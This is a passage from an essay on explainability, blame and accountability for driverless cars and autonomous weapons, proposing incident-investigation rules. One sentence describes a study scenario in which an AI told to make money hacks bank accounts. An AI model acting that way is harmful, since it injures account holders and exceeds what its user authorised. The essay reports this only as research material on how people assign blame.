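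*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reviews several replies to the idea of a responsibility gap. Some philosophers regard even complex algorithms as tools whose behaviour reflects the choices of designers and users. Deborah Johnson argues that a gap arises only if people choose to build and deploy systems that they can't control or understand. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high rank could accept responsibility for a weapon in advance, as some carmakers have promised to do for crashes. Some experts on self-driving cars also seem to look beyond the machine. In the interview study *‘That’s just weird’*, 16 of the 46 experts said that factors outside the car determine its fatal decisions, and several of them named its designers.

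These replies work better for compensation than for punishment. An insurer or a state can agree in advance to pay for harm that nobody foresaw, but it would be unjust to imprison a general for an error the general could not have predicted. Matthias's argument is also weaker for machines that stop learning before release, because people can test a fixed network at length. Explanations gradually narrow the gap, because people can foresee an error once investigators have traced its cause.

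The gap could also make soldiers less careful. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a concern that the more soldiers can blame their technology for what goes wrong, the less incentive they have to prevent it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem, that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control. The Tempe crash partly fits this description, because the operator was the only person charged. But she was looking away from the road, so if there was an injustice, it was mainly that no one else was charged.

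Lawmakers can reduce this risk. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat immunity from most prosecutions over how the car drives while an authorised system is driving it.

### Do explanations shift the blame?

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations could draw blame away from the people behind a machine, even though engineers and lawyers often promote them as a way to trace harm back to those people. People blame others partly for acting on bad reasons, so a machine that gives reasons may seem to deserve blame. An explanation can also make the people affected by a decision wrongly believe they understand and control the system, and then make them seem responsible for the result. Designers choose what the explanations contain, so they can exploit both effects. The argument is mainly about machines and the people they make decisions about, but Lima and colleagues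 add that users may take on responsibility from designers because users are closer to the harm.

Suppose, for example, that the taxi had displayed "unclear object ahead" 0.9 seconds before the collision. The company could say it had warned the safety driver, although she had almost no time to act on the message.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha later tested part of their argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). They asked 209 Americans about an AI system that rejected a job applicant. In different versions, the system gave no explanation, said the applicant lacked experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved. Citing lack of experience made no significant difference to the blame for any of them. The sexist explanation raised blame on the developer and the company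 but not on the system. The type of explanation accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer and 8% for the company. A second experiment, with 406 people and a hospital system that misjudged a patient, gave broadly similar results with smaller effects.

This is evidence against the prediction that explanations shift blame towards the machine, and it suggests that what an explanation reveals matters more than whether one is given. If the taxi's explanation revealed that the company had raised the threshold to please passengers, it might have the same effect as the sexist explanation. But the experiments used one-sentence explanations, involved no crashes, and did not measure how much people blamed the victim.

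People blame machines, with or without explanations. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the system more blameworthy than the user and better able to foresee the outcome. The average foreseeability rating was 67.9 for the system and 38.1 for the user, a fairly large difference of about 0.69 standard deviations. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Joo found across three studies that people blame an AI system more when they think it has something like a human mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

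This matters in court because a machine can't pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks, 69 (36%) gave some fault to the AI system itself. Participants were then told that the system could not legally bear fault and asked to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system, some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than all to the company that deployed it. Much of this was a proportional increase in everyone's share, but in 26 of 95 judgements the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

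One participant first gave the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the system 15%. Once the system no longer had a share, the victim's rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. In a $100,000 claim where compensation is reduced by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000. In a few states, such as Maryland and Alabama, any fault by the victim can bar compensation. The experiment didn't vary the explanations, so it can't show whether a better one would have kept the company's share from falling.

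Evidence from driving supports Elish's concern about operators. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver when a car suddenly handed over control and crashed, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. The driver's lawyer therefore can't assume that jurors who understand this effect of automation will forgive the driver.

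### Reliance and understanding

Explanations can also change what people do before any harm occurs. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. If a safety driver or an officer reacts the same way, an explanation could contribute to the accident it was supposed to prevent.

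The largest experiment with military participants found that they were initially too reluctant to trust a decision-support system used for targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of such a system in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

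According to the abstract, the explanatory features also led to more thoughtful evaluations. But an explanation that makes officers more willing to approve strikes is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. The participants also made hypothetical choices, without the time pressure of a real campaign.

Training may matter too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely to rely too much on the algorithm. However, they had volunteered for the study and had not yet served as officers, and the researchers did not test explanations. Kahn and colleagues also warn against too little trust. They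 write that in 1988 the *Vincennes*'s combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Labels from image-recognition software made no significant difference to their decisions in simple scenes where they trusted what they saw. An officer looking at a blurred image of a vehicle on a distant road might depend on the label much more.

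Better explanations can correct lay people's misunderstandings of how a self-driving car behaves. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), participants watched videos of a car behaving oddly. One group read an explanation from the car's software, while the other read only that the car had learned from expert human drivers. The first group agreed less with a mistaken theory of the car's behaviour. Jurors may benefit in the same way, but the experiment did not test whether people could recognise a false explanation.

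*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) replies to the worry that explanations only shift blame. It argues that someone who endorses an opaque system's advice without knowing the reasons for it is acting as the machine's instrument, whereas someone who knows the reasons can accept or reject them and can then fairly answer for the decision. This argument is persuasive only when the explanation is accurate and the person has time to use it. Brand and Nannini partly acknowledge this when they say that an explanation's value depends on a truthful account of the algorithm. An officer with ten minutes and an accurate explanation might meet both conditions, but a safety driver with 0.9 seconds would not have time to use one.

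### What lawyers need from an explanation

Buiten and colleagues infer what lawyers need from what a claimant has to prove. Their paper is a research proposal based on legal doctrine, not a survey of lawyers. A claimant suing a producer needs evidence that, for instance, a sensor failed or engineers had not trained the system for the place where it was driving. A claimant suing a user needs to know when the user could reasonably rely on the system, what information the user had to judge its decisions, and whether the user could override it.

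Much of the evidence for assigning responsibility comes from company documents rather than from the software. For litigation, according to Buiten and colleagues, IEEE 7001 emphasises records of how a company developed the system, including risk assessments, audit trails and quality management. Buiten and colleagues also want explanations that non-experts can follow. But they warn that the usual techniques for finding which inputs would have changed a decision don't reliably separate causes from correlations, as a court needs them to.

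A court may exclude even a sound explanation. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. A heatmap that stays the same when engineers scramble the network's weights should fail on those grounds. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would apply similar standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, which could include a log entry such as "yielded late because of glare".

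Courts may also be unable to use the best public explanation of a crash. Federal law bars NTSB accident reports from evidence in civil suits for damages, so that the agency can concentrate on safety instead of blame. Lawyers can generally use its investigators' factual reports, but they need their own experts to say what caused the crash.

In a war-crimes case, lawyers would need a record of exactly what the officer's screen showed before the strike, and of anything else the officer could have opened but didn't. A later reconstruction from sharper images might show that the target was obviously an ambulance, but it would not show that the officer could have known this.

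## Writing a requirement when civilian and military needs conflict

A rule for self-driving cars or autonomous weapons could require that people be able to explain the machine's decisions, or it could require proof that the machine seldom makes bad decisions, regardless of how it makes them. The Geneva draft of July 2026, which the ICRC defended, included both requirements. This only postpones the choice until a developer offers a weapon that meets one requirement but not the other.

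### The case for tested behaviour

Doctors have had a similar argument about diagnostic software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. He would judge an opaque program mainly by its proven accuracy.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, similarly argues that soldiers need to know when a weapon will work, which they can learn in training without learning why. Many autonomous weapons already in service, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain little or no AI. Nobody can read a weapon's explanation in time if it attacks unwatched. Even a soldier who is watching has little time to read during combat, and a poor explanation can mislead. Wood cites an image classifier whose heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked much like its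 heatmap for "transverse flute". He also fears that officials will treat explainability as a "check box" and give weapons to soldiers who barely know them.

Wood would rather have a trained handler for each system, as armies do for dogs. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) calls this the "humans-as-handlers" approach. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his dog, but doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same.

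The comparison with dogs has limits. A handler may work with one dog for years, but a loitering munition flies only once. Soldiers could learn how its software behaves by training with other copies, though they would have to learn this again whenever engineers retrained the network. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their weapons to hold fire in doubtful cases, but a legal requirement has to cover forces that do neither.

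His argument is also mainly about the people who use a weapon. He accepts that explanations help engineers design weapons and find out why one went wrong. His argument is therefore a good reason not to expect explanations from the crew that launched the munition at the ambulance, but it is no reason for the army to refuse investigators an explanation afterwards.

### The case against opaque weapons

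In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) argue that opacity makes it harder to obey IHL at every stage of a weapon's life. Reviewers can't list every situation in which an opaque system might fail, and commanders struggle to foresee how it will react to crowds or to an enemy's countermeasures. After a violation, the state may not know what to correct in other systems that use the same algorithm. They conclude that a state arguably can't meet all its duties under IHL if it uses a fully opaque weapon.

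Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders who don't know the basis for a system's recommendation can't properly verify the target or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. That advantage changes during a campaign, and software may not account for the change. The argument works well for decision-support systems but applies less directly to the ambulance case, where the munition chose its target forty minutes after launch and gave the commander no recommendation to examine.

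Neither argument shows that the law requires an explanation for every weapon. Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge that no weapon is perfectly accurate and that one malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful. They also agree with Wood that commanders can't analyse an algorithm while lives are at stake, and they want engineers to do this work during development. The remaining dispute is whether a state may use a weapon that nobody can explain, and the answer depends partly on how much testing can prove.

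### What 271 million miles can prove

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. If the human estimate is right, the true reduction, allowing for chance, is probably between 79% and 85%.

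IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by a US road-safety institute that insurers fund, broadly supports this. It found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. For all crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage, so a rule based on reliability would first have to make them report it.

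Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts worry that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The total also combines many software releases, so a fault in the latest one could take time to affect the total. An injury rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Waymo says the comparison doesn't establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It uses other methods to decide that for each release.

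Even so, a regulator deciding whether to allow these taxis at all would learn more from this record than from an explanation of the network. But the people hurt in the 182 crashes can't learn from the record why they were hurt, or whether the same fault will injure someone else.

### What 300 trials can prove

No army can test a munition over anything like 271 million miles. Suppose it runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

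(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

If a munition completes 300 trials without a failure, the army can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. If the army then fired 1,000 of these munitions, ten could hit the wrong target without contradicting the test. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives a good approximation of the limit, so the army would need about 30,000 such trials to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

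The result also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose ten of the 300 trials involved an ambulance on a dusty road. Ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in that situation. An enemy will also look for conditions in which the weapon fails, whereas most road users don't try to deceive a taxi. Engineers can easily run a million simulated trials, but the tighter limit they get on the failure rate applies only to the simulator.

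Thin evidence of reliability strengthens the case for explanation, mainly because an explanation helps testers choose better trials. If engineers discover that the network responds to dust, they can run all 300 trials with ambulances on dusty roads. They will either find the failure or lower the limit for that situation from 26% to 1%. Commanders can also use a sound explanation to judge conditions that nobody tested. If the network relies on engine heat, they should be wary of its judgments about trucks that have stood in the cold all night.

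Wood and Rebera (2026) acknowledge in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people who use an opaque autonomous weapon may be unable to set suitable limits on it because they don't know what mistakes it could make, or why. Wood and Rebera recommend relying on soldiers' trained judgement and character. But soldiers learn to anticipate a machine's mistakes partly by seeing it make some, and they wouldn't see any in 300 flawless trials.

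An untested explanation of the network can't make up for missing trials. It would make people more confident without adding any evidence. If an explanation has correctly predicted the network's behaviour in 40 scenes, its support comes from those 40 scenes alone.

A reasonable rule for a large taxi fleet would require evidence of reliability before the cars carry passengers, and explanations after serious crashes. For a weapon, the rule should also require a tested account of what its network relies on before anyone uses the weapon. Kwik and Van Engers take a similar position in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), arguing that IHL sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that performance takes priority once a weapon meets both. Their guidelines are qualitative, so whoever writes the rule still has to choose the numerical thresholds.

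### Disclosure and secrecy

Disclosure conflicts with secrecy in both civilian and military life, though to different degrees. Carmakers withhold crash data as trade secrets, much as armies withhold strike data as military secrets. The military reason is often stronger, because a leak can get people killed rather than reduce sales. Sullivan wants more explainability but still thinks that details of how targeting systems work will "undoubtedly and appropriately" stay classified.

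But armies often withhold far more than those details. Marijan observes that Israel has provided little information about how its AI targeting systems in Gaza function. An enemy that has just been attacked already knows where and when the attack happened. It would gain little from learning whether a person approved the target or how old the intelligence was, but it could gain a great deal from learning the attack threshold or the features the network looks for. A requirement can treat these two kinds of information differently and still let an investigator with a security clearance see both.

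### Keeping data and destroying it

A force that expects to lose a vehicle or weapon to the enemy has good reason to destroy the data on board, even though investigators may need it. The conflict is serious when the machine has no radio link and nobody can recover it. In most other cases, encryption, a short transmission before impact and the launcher's records greatly reduce the conflict.

In civilian use, the need to keep records can conflict with privacy. A delivery van films passers-by all day, and European data-protection law requires the company to delete footage of identifiable people that it no longer needs. The company can comply by keeping only the minutes around an incident. An army could adopt a similar rule that lets a commander destroy a recorder only when capture is imminent and requires the commander to report the order. Investigators could then tell whether a recorder was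 destroyed to keep it from the enemy or to hide evidence.

### Publishing what the system looks for

This conflict is much more serious in war. If an inquiry announced that the munition recognises trucks by their hot engines and square outlines, the enemy could cool the engines and change the outlines. It might also disguise its trucks as vehicles the munition ignores, such as ambulances, which would put real ambulances in more danger.

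Kwik and Van Engers mention that designers may add randomness so that an enemy can't exploit a fixed pattern. The randomness also makes the weapon less predictable for its own side and its decisions harder to replay.

Civilian systems face a milder form of the problem. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The companies could fix that weakness or send someone to remove the cone. Few people have a reason to keep looking for new weaknesses in a taxi, whereas an army's opponent will keep looking for as long as the war lasts.

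Keeping secret what the munition can recognize also puts civilians at risk. If medical services knew that its camera couldn't detect painted crosses, they could mark their ambulances with something it could detect. The army could tell them which marking to use without explaining how the network works. Enemy soldiers might copy the marking, but the law of war already forbids them to misuse protective emblems.

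### Simpler models and performance

The Asser Institute (2024), a Dutch centre for international law, summarises the usual view of this trade-off. A simpler model is easier to explain but predicts less well, which makes a weapon less reliable. A more complex model may make fewer errors, but its users are harder to hold accountable for the errors it does make. Sullivan is less sure that the trade-off always exists, and writes that opaque models "may (but also may not)" perform better.

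Engineers face this conflict in cars as well as weapons, and its severity depends heavily on what the rule requires. A system that must explain itself before acting could lose valuable time. At 36 km/h, a van travels a metre in a tenth of a second. Replaying a recorded decision a month later causes no such delay, so a rule about explanation after an incident requires storage and engineering time but has little or no effect on performance. Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost, including the cost of creating and storing logs, and think an explanation is worth requiring only when its benefits to society exceed the total cost.

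When a simpler model is worse, the choice depends on how much worse, and small trials may not show this. Suppose an opaque network misidentifies 3 targets in 300 trials and a simpler one misidentifies 9. If the two were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. An army that chose the opaque network on this evidence might be giving up the ability to explain mistakes in return for an advantage that doesn't exist. If 30,000 trials showed the same proportions, the army would have to weigh about 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 attacks against the value of understanding them, and the simpler network would be hard to defend.

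### One network in two vehicles

Carmakers already adapt civilian vehicles for armies. In October 2026, according to CBT News, GM Defense unveiled a concept for an unmanned army version of the Chevrolet Silverado 3500HD pickup.

Suppose a company sells the same perception network for a driverless delivery van and an unmanned army supply truck. In the truck, the network also labels approaching vehicles for a soldier who operates a gun by remote control. Kwik and Van Engers note that the same perception software may serve both navigation and target recognition.

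The two inquiries are looking for the same fault in the network, which is bad at classifying long, rounded objects. In the city, it labels a cyclist carrying a rolled-up carpet on his shoulder as a signpost, and the van brakes too late. In the war, it labels a family car with a carpet on the roof as a vehicle with a mounted gun, and the soldier fires at it.

Suppose a company's vans and an army's trucks share a software flaw. If a civilian inquiry finds the flaw first and publishes it, the army can fix its trucks, but its enemy learns how to confuse them. If the army finds it first and classifies it, the vans keep hitting cyclists. The requirement therefore needs to let each side warn the other. The army could tell the company only the software version and the kind of object involved, and leave out the place, the mission and the attack.

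The army also can't fully protect this secret, because anyone who can get hold of a van can test the same network for months. The army could retrain its copy to make such testing less useful, but then it would learn less about its trucks from the vans' evidence.

Evidence that a system is reliable in one setting transfers poorly to another, even if the system isn't retrained. Civilian roads have markings, signs and rules about who goes first, and a battlefield may have none of these. Suppose the army truck has driven 30,000 miles off-road without an injury. By the same calculation as for the munition, this shows only that it causes fewer than about 100 injury crashes per million miles. That limit is roughly 150 times Waymo's rate on city streets, and millions of safe miles in vans would not lower it much.

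### Draft clauses for the van and the truck

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends specifying how people will be able to test a system, so that the system supports explanation and diagnosis. Engineers can rarely add this support after an accident. The following clauses are meant to be specific enough for an engineer to build to and an inspector to check. The time limits are proposals, and a regulator might reasonably choose others.

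| Clause | Delivery van | Army truck |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | The van touches a person, injures anyone, or records a near miss in its raw radar data. | The truck, or an attack that relied on its labels, harms a civilian, a friendly soldier or a protected object. A credible report from outside the army also counts. |
| Data kept | Keep the sensor input, labels, all scores, planned path, settings and software version from 30 seconds before the event to 10 seconds after it. Store them for three years. | Keep the same data, plus the orders, the soldier's display and the approval. Encrypt them and store them for ten years. Destroy them early only to prevent capture, and report the order. |
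| Who may read it | The regulator and public investigators read everything. The injured person's expert reads everything about the event, in confidence if necessary. The public gets a report. | Cleared investigators outside the chain of command read everything. A court or legislative committee can read the full report in private. Families and the public get a summary. |
| Deadline | Secure the data within 24 hours. Report the basic facts within 5 days and the explanation within 90. | Secure the data within 24 hours of learning of the event. Publish the basic facts within 30 days and the summary within a year. |
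| Questions to be answered | What did the system detect, and when? How did it label this? What change would have prevented the harm? Did the fault lie in the code, the settings or the training? Who knew of it? Which other vehicles share it? | Answer the same questions. Also state what the commander expected, what the soldier saw, and whether the enemy interfered. |
| Faithfulness test | An expert independent of the maker removes the stated cause from the recording, repeats this with a control, and uses the explanation to predict new cases. | Run the same test at a secure site. If no recording survives, use staged scenes and describe the result as a tendency, not the cause of this event. |
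| Consequence if no explanation can be given | Suspend the software in all similar conditions until the maker shows that it is safe there. A court may presume a defect. | Stop using the labels to approve fire in all similar conditions. A named senior officer may grant an exception for up to 30 days, in writing. Compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. |

The two columns differ most on who may read the result and least on what investigators must find out and how they must test it, since both vehicles use the same network. The army gets longer to report because its investigators may not be able to reach the site, but it has the same deadline for securing the data because the truck's recorder overwrites old data as quickly as the van's.

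The army's trigger includes reports from outside because the soldier may never learn who was in the car. Some of these reports would be false, and an enemy might send many false ones. Investigators could dismiss reports that don't match the time and place of any engagement in the army's own records.

The last clause applies when people have looked honestly and failed to find the cause. It restricts the software but doesn't punish anyone. If admitting that the cause is unknown brought a severe penalty, a company would have a strong reason to offer a plausible story instead. Hiding or altering data should bring a separate and much heavier penalty.

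The clause also gives both owners a reason to want an explanation. Once the army knows that rolled carpets cause the error, it can tell soldiers to ignore the labels on cars with long objects on the roof. Until then, "similar conditions" might mean every civilian car, and the army would lose most of the software's benefit. The 30-day exception is the weakest part of the draft, because an army at war could renew it indefinitely. Requiring a different officer to approve each renewal, and reporting the number of renewals to the legislature, would at least make repeated renewals visible.

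### What military air-crash inquiries have tried

Armed forces have long investigated crashes of secret aircraft, and some of their methods would suit autonomous weapons. The US Air Force commonly runs two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board tries to prevent another crash. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force keeps their statements and the board's deliberations private. An accident board then gathers evidence separately and writes a report for families, lawyers and the public. By law, courts can't use the accident board's opinion about the cause as evidence.

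In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court protected confidential statements to Air Force safety investigators but allowed access to mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage. A similar division would work for software. Engineers could speak to the safety inquiry in confidence, while recordings, replays and test results went to both the inquiry and the court. A replay doesn't depend on anyone's promise of confidentiality, so apart from military secrecy, there is little reason to keep it from a court.

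The Air Force's model has a serious weakness for this purpose because its own officers lead both inquiries. Britain has sometimes appointed an outside investigator. After a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, the government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to lead an independent review. His public report of 2009 criticised named people at the Ministry of Defence and two contractors, and called the preparation of the aircraft's safety case a "lamentable job". The ministry set up a new aviation safety regulator the following year. The review shows that an outsider can examine a military aircraft in detail and publish severe criticism during a war. However, an investigator of a target-recognition network would have to withhold more, because the network is more sensitive than the Nimrod's fuel system was.

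The 1994 crash of an RAF Chinook helicopter on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, which killed all 29 people on board, shows the risk of leaving such questions to the force itself. The helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and the Ministry of Defence's test pilots had refused to fly that version until engineers resolved problems with its engine-control software. Two senior RAF officers nevertheless found the dead pilots grossly negligent. That finding was set aside only in 2011, after an independent review led by Lord Philip, a retired judge. Nobody has established the cause, and the ministry has sealed some documents until 2094.

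Sealing a record can still be a useful compromise if the rule limits who controls the seal and for how long. The army could deposit an encrypted copy with a court or an inspector outside the defence ministry. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered it. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but an investigator could use it years later to check that the record was the original. The hash couldn't show that the army had deposited everything. A judge could review the seal every five years, since a truck's software needs less protection as it ages.

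The government that grants investigators their security clearances can usually withdraw them, which gives it a way to put pressure on the investigators. A legislature could reduce this pressure by appointing a standing panel for fixed terms and requiring a judge to approve any withdrawal. The panel would still belong to the state that fired the weapon, so victims' families abroad might trust it more if it included a member from an allied or neutral country. The army would probably accept such a member only for investigations of its less secret systems.

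The investigators, and not the army, should write the public summary. The army could ask them to remove a phrase, but would have to give its reason to them in writing. For the car with the carpet on its roof, the summary could read:

> The truck's software misread an object on the roof of a family car and wrongly labelled the car as armed. A soldier saw the label and a live image, and fired six seconds later. We reproduced the error and confirmed its cause. The army had received no earlier report of this fault. It has stopped using these labels to approve fire until a corrected version passes our tests.

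The army might oppose including the phrase "an object on the roof", because an enemy could experiment with roof loads. The investigators could remove the sentence containing it. The family would still learn that the software was wrong, that a soldier had six seconds to notice, and that the army had stopped using the labels, but they would have to trust the investigators about the rest.
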